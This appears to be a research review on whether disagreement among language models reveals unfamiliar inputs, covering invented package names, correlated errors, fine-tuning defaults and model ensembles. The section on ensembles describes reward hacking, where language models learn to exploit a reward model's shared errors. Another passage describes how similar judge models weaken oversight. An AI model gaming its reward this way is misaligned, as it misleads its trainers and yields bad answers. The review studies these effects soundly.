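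Models can still agree when they answer freely. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree" and asked for one word, without listing options. For the tree prompt, 95% of the answers were "oak". When he asked for any word, 46% were "serendipity". Across 96 categories, the median share for the most common answer was 58%. Parikh matched words exactly, which avoids the problems with embedding similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues raised.

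Word frequency alone does not explain the models' agreement. In 82 of the 96 categories, the answer models gave most often was not the one most common in ordinary text. Choosing among the same answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text would produce the models' top answer 12% of the time on average, compared with the 63% that Parikh observed. The models' answers were also more uniform than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data.

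His panel included models from 2026, and those from major labs were slightly more uniform than the rest. An ensemble of the best-known commercial models may therefore be less varied than the number of companies suggests.

The census covered concepts that every model knows, such as trees, so its results don't directly show how models respond to unfamiliar ones. They do show that knowing a concept doesn't determine whether models' free answers match. Models presumably know plenty about virtues, but when asked to name one, their answers varied widely, and the top answer, honesty, accounted for only 23%. Agreement seems to depend on whether the prompt has one obvious answer. If the same is true of invented terms, models will agree on terms whose parts suggest a single reading, such as "levamisole dermatitis", and disagree on terms that suggest nothing in particular.

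### Invented package names

Software offers more examples of free invention, because language models sometimes write code that calls for a package that doesn't exist. Packages are collections of ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry. Researchers can check each name against the registry, so they don't need a judge model to decide what counts as an invention.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated an experiment that Spracklen and colleagues had run on 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In the original experiment, the models invented 205,474 distinct names, and 81% of those names were each invented by only one model. This looks like strong evidence that different models invent different names.

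Churilov gave the same programming prompts, almost 40,000 of them, to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They invented 2,282 distinct names for packages in the Python and JavaScript registries. He measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of names that two models both invented divided by the number that at least one of them invented. The average over the ten pairs of models was 0.219, with a range from 0.173 to 0.342. All five models invented 104 of the same names. (Earlier versions of the paper reported 127. Churilov removed, among others, 26 names that came from correct code.)

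If two models invent equally many names, a Jaccard index of 0.219 means that each shares about 36% of its names with the other. The index sounds low partly because it divides the number of shared names by the number of distinct names from both models combined.

An overlap of 36% can be hundreds of times what chance would produce, depending on how many names the models could have invented. Suppose two models each invent 700 names, about the number in this experiment, by joining two words from a list of 1,000. There are then a million possible names, and the models would share about half a name by chance (700 × 700 / 1,000,000). At an index of 0.219, they share about 250.

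The figure of a million is only illustrative, and models that answer the same prompts will invent names on the same topics. A much stricter comparison limits the possible names to the 2,282 that at least one of the five models invented. If each model drew 700 of these at random, the average index would be about 0.18, not far below the real one. But only about six names would be common to all five models, compared with the actual 104. So the overlap is concentrated in a small core of names that every model tends to produce.

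The 104 names in this core are less than 5% of the distinct inventions, but they account for 42% of the times that a model used a nonexistent name (2,699 of 6,363). Counting distinct names, as in the 81% figure from the older models, gives a name invented once the same weight as one that models produce repeatedly, so it makes models look more different than a user would find them.

Just over half of the 104 shared names are one character away from the name of an existing package. In these cases the models may be slightly misremembering the same package rather than independently inventing the same name.

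#### The Rust study

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found that the overlap between models' inventions depends on the type of invention. A crate is a package in the programming language Rust, and it contains named sections called modules. Six models wrote code for 2,794 tasks, and 22% of the crates the code referred to didn't exist. In nearly half of these cases, the model had used the name of a real module as if it were a crate.

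For these misplaced module names, the average Jaccard index between two models was 0.44, and 55% of the distinct names appeared in the output of more than one model. For all other nonexistent names, the index was 0.16, and 25% appeared in the output of more than one model. This makes sense because there are a limited number of well-known modules to confuse with crates, but many ways to make up a new name.

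The exact figures may be unreliable, because five of the ten most frequent nonexistent names that Zheng and colleagues list are standard Rust types with a stray "t" in front, such as "thashset" for HashSet. These look like tab characters that the extraction program misread, not names that a model invented. It is unclear whether such errors raise or lower the overlap, but the difference between 0.44 and 0.16 is large, and its direction is plausible.

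Both package studies measure how much models' invented names overlap when the names from all prompts are pooled, so they don't show how often two models invent the same name in reply to the same prompt, which a disagreement score would measure. The prompts were also mostly ordinary programming tasks, so the studies don't show how models respond to a concept that is new to them.

### Splitting over whether to answer

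When a concept doesn't exist, some models can define the term while others say they don't know it, which is a more basic disagreement than giving different definitions. Jung and Gonen's results suggest that this happens often. Averaged over all their questions about nonexistent concepts, the rate of substantive answers ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

The rates for one kind of question, what an invented technical term means, show what an ensemble would do.

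| Model | Share of invented terms that the model defined |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9% |

The rates add up to about 2.2, so on average two of the six models would define an invented term and four would decline. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 would split on at least 78% of the terms, the difference between their rates, while Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 could split on at most 20%. How often this kind of disagreement appears therefore depends heavily on which models are compared.

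A larger model can define more made-up terms than a smaller one. Llama 3 70B defined 51% of the terms, about twice the rate of Llama 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro defined 35%, but when asked whether such terms exist, it wrongly accepted fewer than 3%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap. When asked directly, models could often tell that a paragraph described a made-up concept, but when answering questions about the concept, they seldom chose an added option stating that it didn't exist. Asking each model whether a term exists before asking what it means may therefore be more useful than comparing definitions.

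When some models answer and others decline, the split is a good warning of an unfamiliar concept only if such splits are rarer on familiar ones. Jung and Gonen found that the models that declined most often on nonexistent concepts also tended to decline more on common ones. An ensemble that combines a model that often declines with one that rarely does will therefore sometimes split on common concepts too.

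Refusals can also distort a score that compares text. Some models reply that they don't recognise a term, while others suggest a misspelling, request context or guess from the term's parts. Of the 64 refusals that Jung and Gonen read, 36% made specific claims about related concepts and 17% contained something false. Two models that both decline to define a term can therefore produce quite different text, or identical text if both reply "unknown". It seems better to separate refusals from definitions first and compare only the definitions.

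Differences between two models' definitions of a nonexistent concept matter more when the models answer more often. In Jung and Gonen's main test, models gave a substantive answer to a third of the questions about nonexistent concepts on average. If two models each answer at that rate and decide independently, both decline 44% of the time, exactly one answers 44% of the time, and both answer 11% of the time, so whether their definitions match affects only that last 11%. If both models answer as readily as Gemma 3 does on invented terms, they both give a definition 76% of the time, and a user depends almost entirely on whether the definitions differ.

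Different models' decisions to comply or refuse aren't independent. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that named nonexistent software or asked for something impossible. The models went along with 54% of the requests and refused 31%. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%. On 33 of the requests, at least 16 of the 17 models produced ungrounded code. For these requests, adding more models to the ensemble would rarely produce a refusal that could serve as a warning.

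The models mostly refused requests that looked odd. They caught misspelled package names 86% of the time, but wrote code for correctly spelled, fictional names 94% of the time. Dasu and colleagues labelled each reply as a fabrication or a refusal and did not compare the fabrications. One of their examples suggests that a comparison might help, because a model said that a nonexistent package came from Microsoft, a detail that other models may not repeat.

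Newer commercial models do better when the prompt includes an option for not knowing. In a separate test, Li and Shi showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names and asked which one they knew more about, with "neither" as a permitted answer. In 684 pairs of a fictional name and a familiar one, a model chose the fictional name only once. When both names were fictional, the models answered "neither" at least 95% of the time. A rule that treats agreement as a sign of familiarity would wrongly classify these fictional names as familiar, because the models correctly agree on them.

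Models may handle partly familiar concepts worse than entirely new ones. *HalluLens* (2025) asked models about nonexistent things in real places and found that they made up more when the place was moderately well known than when it was obscure or famous. It attributes this to models detecting when they have no information about a place, and having enough information about a famous place to identify the invention. Similarly, Li and Shi's verdicts split most in the middle.

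If the same holds for written descriptions, disagreement would rise as concepts become rarer and fall again once no model knows anything about them. Rare and nonexistent concepts would then be poor substitutes for each other in tests of disagreement, even though Jung and Gonen found that models refuse them at similar rates. When one model describes a rare concept correctly and another invents a description, the two will differ. This source of disagreement is missing for nonexistent concepts because no model can describe them correctly, so a method that does well on rare terms could do much worse on completely new ones.

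## Why do separately built models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance predicts, and more accurate models do so more often. Researchers have measured these correlated errors well on multiple-choice tests, but the causes are less clear. Some causes, such as shared training data, can give models the same false belief about a subject they have read about, while others, such as default answers, matter most when the models know nothing about the subject.

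### How often wrong answers coincide

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took models' answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to the questions both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
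| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who didn't know the answer would probably also agree more than a third of the time on Helm. The leaderboards don't include human answers, so we can't tell how much more often.

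Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

They then used regression to estimate which features go with more agreement on errors. The table gives the rate for a typical pair, followed by the change in percentage points for each feature.

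| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair from different companies | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On Helm, which includes many commercial models, accuracy mattered much more than which company built the model. When two accurate models from different companies both err, they would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with 62% for two models of average accuracy from the same company. The features explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm. The tiny standard errors are probably too small, because the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs all come from the same 349 models.

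The pattern also appeared outside multiple-choice tests. Twenty models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and a typical pair's deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference in this task.

### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

How often two models agree is a misleading measure of their similarity, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, give the same answer to at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by using chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

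The observed agreement is the chance that answers drawn from the two models match, averaged over all questions. For each question, this is the sum of p(a) × q(a) over the options, as in the first section. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

expected = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

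Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options in a question. The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to pick the same wrong option. CAPA is 0 for unrelated models and at most 1.

Suppose two models with 90% accuracy agree on 85% of a set of four-option questions, while two with 50% accuracy agree on only 60%. The agreement expected from accuracy alone is 81.3% for the first pair and 33.3% for the second, so their CAPA scores are 0.20 and 0.40. After adjusting for accuracy, the second pair is more similar, even though it agrees less often.

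CAPA improves on an older measure, error consistency, which counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ. Two models that always gave different wrong answers would get a perfect score on the older measure.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Average CAPA rose clearly with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are trained on example requests and replies.

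One weakness is that the expected rate treats all questions as equally hard. On a real test, most people get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so two people who had never met would also score above 0 for similarity. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason for the trend. The regression on shared errors, which leaves out questions that either model got right, gives a similar result, so the finding seems fairly secure for models up to early 2025.

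The evidence that the trend has continued is less clear. In his one-word survey, Parikh found that later releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave more conventional answers than earlier ones, while several of Claude's fifth-generation models moved away from the common answers. When he compared only models of a similar tier, he found no significant trend overall.

Shared errors also distort grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. An experiment that uses such a judge to identify wrong answers will therefore miss some of the errors that models share.

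### Questions that every model misses

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, looked at 160 questions that all 37 models in his sample got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had picked among these at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions, which implies an average of about 60%.

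On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which the answer key marked wrong. In six of these cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley thinks such cases are exceptional, and they can't explain the many more questions on which fewer models agreed.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found even more overlap in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may exaggerate the overlap. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%.

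Manrique and colleagues also took a majority vote among the 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 74.5% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They blame correlated errors for the gap between the vote and the best model, and note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But 15 random guesses would include the right answer to 98.7% of four-option questions, so that figure isn't evidence that the group collectively knew the law. Including many weaker models probably explains part of the gap.

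Some of the hardest questions concerned material the models could not have known. One depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that Manrique and colleagues classed as too recent for the models' training data, and only one of the 15 models answered it correctly. Others referred to a document that the prompt left out. The models could not search the web, and they had to choose an option.

### Common training data

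Large language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of web text, so an obvious explanation is that they absorb the same associations and mistakes. The best evidence comes from base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been instruction-tuned.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied metaphors, a common example in the dispute over how similar models' writing is. They tuned the base model of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that used none of the topics or images under study. The model still came to favour one image for four of the five test topics. They then added a single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. The tuned model did not adopt it and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Adding a single example of an image the model already favoured had a large effect, and such images then appeared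 in 48% to 92% of the answers.

The preferences seem to come from the earlier training, though repetition can override them. Five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for a model to learn it.

Base models from different developers shared some of these preferences. After a prompt written in the style of an assistant's reply, the base models of Llama, OLMo and Qwen each compared doubt to a shadow, and language to a bridge, more often than to anything else. Llama most often compared time to a river, while OLMo and Qwen most often compared it to a thief. All three had different most common comparisons for nostalgia. Overlapping training data may give models similar sets of possible comparisons without making them choose the same one.

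Parikh found a similar pattern in single words. He took the few most popular answers in each category and checked how base models ranked them. The base models put the answer most common among his 105 models first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Instruction tuning didn't raise that share, but it made the models give that answer more often. In the largest model with published intermediate stages, the share of answers that matched the most common one rose from 23% to 54%.

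In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four model families answered factual questions about 300 writing systems, and their errors leaned in nearly the same direction on the same features. The paper attributes this to shared web text. That is plausible, but none of these studies changed the pretraining data to test whether the errors would change too. Fortier and colleagues also report that word frequency in the training text did not by itself predict which answers models converge on.

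### Training on other models' outputs

Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, which could pass mistakes from one company's models to another's. There is little direct evidence of this. Text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 give nearly identical answers, perhaps because one derives from the other or both derive from a third model, but this is speculation. Models with the same base architecture also agree more, which is better evidence of inheritance because many of the Hugging Face models are modified versions of a few base models. This shows that models inherit errors along with weights, which is different from learning them from another model's text.

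Parikh traced one shared answer, "serendipity", to training data. When he asked the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word, it never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts. After instruction tuning, it chose the word 14% of the time. The tuning data contained simulated uses of a random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. If a language model wrote those examples, OLmo acquired the preference from another model. But later training stages reduced the rate to 2%, so such examples can't fully explain why so many other models favour the word.

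### Clues in the question

Models can also reach the same wrong answer because the question's wording suggests it. Bradley took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages that contained the answers, and asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time.

He then removed the questions too and told the model to choose from the options alone. In one case it still chose the same option, so its preference did not depend on the question. In another it switched, which suggests that the question's wording had guided the first choice. An option's position influenced the choice much less than its text did. Ali, by contrast, found a preference for particular answer letters, but it came mainly from one small model. A habit of weak models also poorly explains why errors overlap more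 among accurate ones.

An invented term such as "levamisole dermatitis" can work the same way, because its parts give every model the same clue. Such clues may explain why models so often picked the intended answers about made-up concepts in *Shared Imagination*. They would also explain part of the effect of accuracy, since more accurate models are better at detecting the same clues.

### Default answers

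When a model gets little useful information from a question, it may fall back on an answer that hardly depends on the question at all. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks' predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction that a network could make without seeing the input:

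constant = the prediction f with the lowest average loss L(f, yᵢ) over all training examples

Here yᵢ is the correct output for training example i, and the loss L measures how bad a prediction is. If 70% of the training pictures show cats and 30% show dogs, a classifier's constant is 70% cat and 30% dog.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and usually adds a learned constant. The weights respond mainly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input contains fewer of these patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the added constants largely determine the output. When Kang, Setlur and colleagues set the signal near the end of a network to zero, the output was close to the predicted constant.

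The drift appeared on eight datasets, nearly all of them images, with different kinds of networks and loss functions. It did not occur for some unusual inputs, such as adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network.

Two networks trained on the same mix of answers have the same constant output. If both drift toward it as described, they should agree more on very unfamiliar inputs, whereas the disagreement hypothesis predicts that they should agree less. Kang, Setlur and colleagues didn't test this by comparing networks with each other.

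#### What sets the default in a language model

A language model's default response to unfamiliar questions seems to depend on its fine-tuning. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that fine-tuning examples about things the base model doesn't know teach it how to respond to unfamiliar questions in general. The model can't work out the right answers from what it knows, but it can learn what the answers usually look like.

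They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on datasets that differed only in their unfamiliar examples. In one version, the correct letters for unfamiliar multiple-choice questions were spread evenly over A to D. The model's predictions on new questions approached an even spread as the questions became less familiar. In another version, the answers to the unfamiliar examples were half B and half C, and the predictions approached that split instead. On familiar questions, both models still favoured the right answer.

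On trivia questions, a model trained with unfamiliar examples labelled "I don't know" gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When the researchers instead gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen examples, how often the model gave that reply no longer depended on familiarity.

Rewards have a similar effect. In one experiment, the model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options lost 1.75 points on average. When the model also lost 3 points for declining to answer, guessing was better, and it increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. It increasingly declined when there was no penalty for doing so.

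When two models know nothing about a four-option question and fall back on their defaults, how often they agree depends on those defaults.

| First model's default | Second model's default | Chance that one answer from each matches | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | "I don't know" | 100% | 0 bits |
| B or C, equally often | B or C, equally often | 50% | 0 bits |
| A to D, equally often | A to D, equally often | 25% | 0 bits |
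| "I don't know" | A to D, equally often | 0% | 1 bit |

The inputs are equally unfamiliar to the models in every row, so the differences in agreement come from choices that developers made during fine-tuning. Depending on those choices, the models can agree completely, partly or not at all. The disagreement term therefore detects unfamiliar inputs only when the developers chose differently.

The evidence from language models comes from one fairly small model and mostly short answers. In long answers, a model's default is more likely to be a type of reply than a fixed text. A model that has learned to write detailed biographies of people it doesn't know will keep doing so, but the names and dates can vary. Defaults may therefore make models' descriptions of unfamiliar concepts agree more in format and tone than in content.

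#### A shared default for numbers

Models' estimates of unknown quantities suggest that a default can be in the content of an answer itself. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if pulled towards a middle value. A typical model tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate those above it.

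Models that know little about a quantity tend to guess near a typical size. This is reasonable, since a person who knew little would also do well to guess that way, but it makes ignorant models agree. However, this tendency explained only about 17% of the error that each model repeated from one attempt to the next. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed its effect, different models' errors on the same questions still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Flawed answer keys explained little of this correlation, and the rest could come from text the models have in common or from the questions themselves.

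### Inventing, repeating or stopping

A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may repeat itself instead of giving a plausible answer. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models lists to complete, such as 25 manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura", a made-up artist. They distinguish three fallback behaviours: repeating the same text, producing monotonous variations on it, and inventing facts.

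Weaker models mostly repeated themselves, while stronger ones invented more. In the Pythia family, whose models differ in size but share their training data, the proportion of invented items about fictitious subjects rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and none of the models declined to answer. Longer training and instruction tuning also generally shifted models from repetition to invention, though the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B more often stopped early or changed the subject.

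This means stronger models could disagree more, because two invented lists can differ in many ways. But Ivgi and colleagues counted inventions without comparing them across models, so their results don't show whether this happens. They also tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and some newer models are much more likely to respond that a name is unfamiliar.

### Do more varied ensembles help?

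If models make the same mistakes because they have too much in common, an ensemble of models that have less in common should work better. An early test involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors and get high scores for bad answers, which is called reward hacking. Researchers hoped an ensemble would help because its members would disagree about such answers.

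In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times to produce 25 reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. They disagreed more on answers from a language model that had been trained to score well with one of them, especially if they came from different original copies. Two reward models from different copies gave their highest scores to different answers, out of 16 candidates, more than half the time.

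In this case, disagreement did rise on unusual inputs, and it made ensembles useful. Five reward models from different original copies gave better results than five from the same copy, and both groups did better than a single reward model.

Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Sometimes all members gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question, and language models learned to exploit such shared errors. Summaries became too short when training rewarded factual accuracy and too wordy when it rewarded general quality. Training makes a language model more likely to produce answers that the whole ensemble overrates, so shared errors do more damage there than when someone asks several models about a term.

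According to a short review in *UMM-RM* (2025), some later work reduced the computing resources such ensembles need by letting members share most of their network. This sharing also gives the members more in common.

Newer studies have tested whether models from different families make more varied errors, with disappointing results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found no consistent benefit from mixing families among models that judge answers. Changing only the training seed was worse, with a second copy of the same judge adding just 11% of what an independent judge would. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The gain from replacing the first judge's verdicts ranged from 3 points, where the new verdicts had the most similar errors, to 10 points,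 where they had the least similar ones, but the study compared only six arrangements.

Fortuna and Bertalanič put the cost of correlation in terms of an effective number of independent answers. For N answers whose errors have an average correlation ρ,

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from 30 such models would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent answers. Thirty answers from a single model, with a correlation of 0.91, would be equivalent to 1.10. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams each built from just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of the best model alone.

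Models that differ more from each other seem to share fewer errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared several generative language models with RoBERTa, an older, smaller text model, at sorting documents into categories. Pairs of generative models shared on average 52% of the errors that either made. RoBERTa shared only about a quarter with them, perhaps because it relied more on the labelled examples for the task and less on general associations. But RoBERTa can't write definitions, so it could not simply be added to an ensemble that describes unfamiliar concepts.

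The practical lesson is to choose models by how differently they err on questions with known answers, not by company name. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the most accurate models are the best choice if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model that errs differently can add more. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends remeasuring the correlation whenever a developer updates a model.

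### How much of the signal survives

Correlated errors make disagreement a weaker warning, but not a useless one. The results of Kim, Garg and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much weaker. Besides how often models agree when both are wrong, they report how often typical pairs agree overall and how often both give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. For two equally accurate models from different companies, these rates determine s and e in the earlier formula, AUROC = 1 − (s + e)/2.

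| | Hugging Face, average models | Helm, average models | Helm, more accurate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the other model repeats (s) | 30% | 34% | 45% |
| Right answers that the other model contradicts (e) | 30% | 17% | 7% |
| AUROC for wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AUROC if shared wrong answers were only as common as random picking implies | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The "more accurate" models are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy. The estimates apply averages over many pairs to a single pair, but the Helm figure is close to the 0.76 that Gorbett and Jana measured by comparing two models' answers to similar questions.

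Models' preference for the same wrong options therefore lowers the AUROC of disagreement by roughly 0.1, but it still performs well above chance. Disagreement doesn't seem to become less useful as models become more accurate, because on Helm the rise in s and the fall in e cancel almost exactly.

This helps with detecting errors on familiar subjects, but detecting unfamiliar questions depends much more on which answers the models default to. Two average models on Helm gave different answers to 31% of ordinary questions. If both guess evenly among four options whenever a question is unfamiliar, they disagree on 75% of unfamiliar questions, and disagreement detects those questions with an AUROC of 0.72. If both guess evenly between the same two options, the AUROC falls to 0.59. If both default to the same single option, it is 0.34, and the unfamiliar questions look safer than the familiar ones.

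## What makes models disagree when they are not ignorant?

Models often disagree on familiar inputs. A question can have several readings or several good answers, or one model may be better than another. A system that treats disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar input will raise a false alarm in each of these cases.

### The ordinary rate of disagreement

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers to 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 disciplines, and 448 from GPQA. Pairs of models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions. When weaker models were included, disagreement between pairs reached 76% on MMLU-Pro and 70% on GPQA. The prompts were fixed and the models did not sample their answers at random, so chance doesn't explain the differences.

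Each question has one right answer, so disagreement means at least one model is wrong. But the questions cover established subjects, so disagreement is mostly a false warning that the input is unfamiliar. If models disagree on 16% of familiar inputs, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones can't exceed 0.92, even if they disagree on every unfamiliar input. At 38%, the limit is 0.81.

False alarms matter more when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts are unfamiliar, and two models disagree on all 50 and on a quarter of the rest. A system that warns of every disagreement raises about 288 warnings, and only 17% of them concern unfamiliar prompts.

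Both tests are hard, so models probably disagree less on everyday questions. More accurate models also have less room to disagree.

### Five sources of false alarms

The first example in the table comes from Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*. The others are made up.

| Source | Question | One model's answer | Another model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*? | Sterling Holloway (1967 film) | Scarlett Johansson (2016 film) |
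| Several valid descriptions | What is a circle? | All the points at a given distance from a centre | The curve that encloses the most area for its length |
| Emphasis or length | What is photosynthesis? | One sentence | Several paragraphs on its chemistry |
| Contested values | What is a fair income tax? | Everyone pays the same share | Richer people pay a larger share |
| Unequal ability | What is 487 × 36? | 17,532 | 17,432 |

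In the first example, both answers are right, but the models may differ in what they have learned. Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, which covers all the valid readings of a question, from model ambiguity, which covers only the readings that a given model has learned and can answer. A model that has learned about only one of the films will give that film's actor, and a reader can't tell from the answer that the model's knowledge is incomplete.

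A difference in length can produce a high disagreement score without any contradiction. Suppose a long description makes ten claims and a short one supports only two of them. Average support is then 0.2 by the claim-by-claim measure, and disagreement is 0.8, even if every claim in both descriptions is true.

Models of unequal ability must sometimes disagree. If one model gets 85% of questions right and another gets 60%, their answers must differ on at least 25%. False alarms can also occur because some models decline to answer more readily than others, and because the similarity floor varies between prompts.

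Different readings of an instruction can have large effects. Yang and Wang had eight models judge whether news fragments from Russian state television attributed economic news to Russian officials. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 120B disagreed on half of the fragments. Yang and Wang also repeated a published analysis with each model's labels. GPT-OSS's labels supported the original finding that the channel mentioned officials more often with good news than with bad, while Gemma's supported the opposite. Yang and Wang conclude that the models interpret the task differently. That is plausible, but one model might be worse at the task. Comparing the models with people helps to separate these explanations.

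### Texts that divide people too

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested whether models disagree about the same texts as people do. They took one yes-or-no labelling task, such as deciding whether a passage treats climate change as a security issue, from each of 14 published political science studies, and drew 100 texts for each task. Thirteen models released between May 2024 and April 2026 labelled the texts. The three researchers also labelled them, using the same written instructions and without discussing difficult cases.

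They measured the models' disagreement about each text by Gini impurity:

Gini impurity = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of models that answer "yes". The result is the probability that two labels drawn at random, with replacement, differ. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. If 10 of the 13 models answer "yes", the probability is 2 × 10/13 × 3/13 ≈ 0.36.

| | Average when the human coders were unanimous | Average when they split |
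|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.075 (565 texts) | 0.250 (135 texts) |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.085 (440 texts) | 0.239 (260 texts) |

For comparison, one dissenting model out of 13 gives 0.14, and two give 0.26. The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the human coders.

Texts on which the coders disagreed made up 28% of the total but accounted for roughly 55% of the models' disagreement. The other 45% came from texts on which the coders agreed, so ambiguity that people notice is only part of the explanation. However, three people can agree on an ambiguous text by chance.

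The models and the coders, who were PhD students, may have lacked the same background knowledge. To check the coders against specialists, Nakamura and colleagues asked five subject experts to label twenty texts from each of two studies, the ten on which the models disagreed least and the ten on which they disagreed most. Pairs of experts agreed 93% of the time on the first group but only 60% on the second, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses. The sample is small, but it suggests that expertise doesn't settle how to label the second group.

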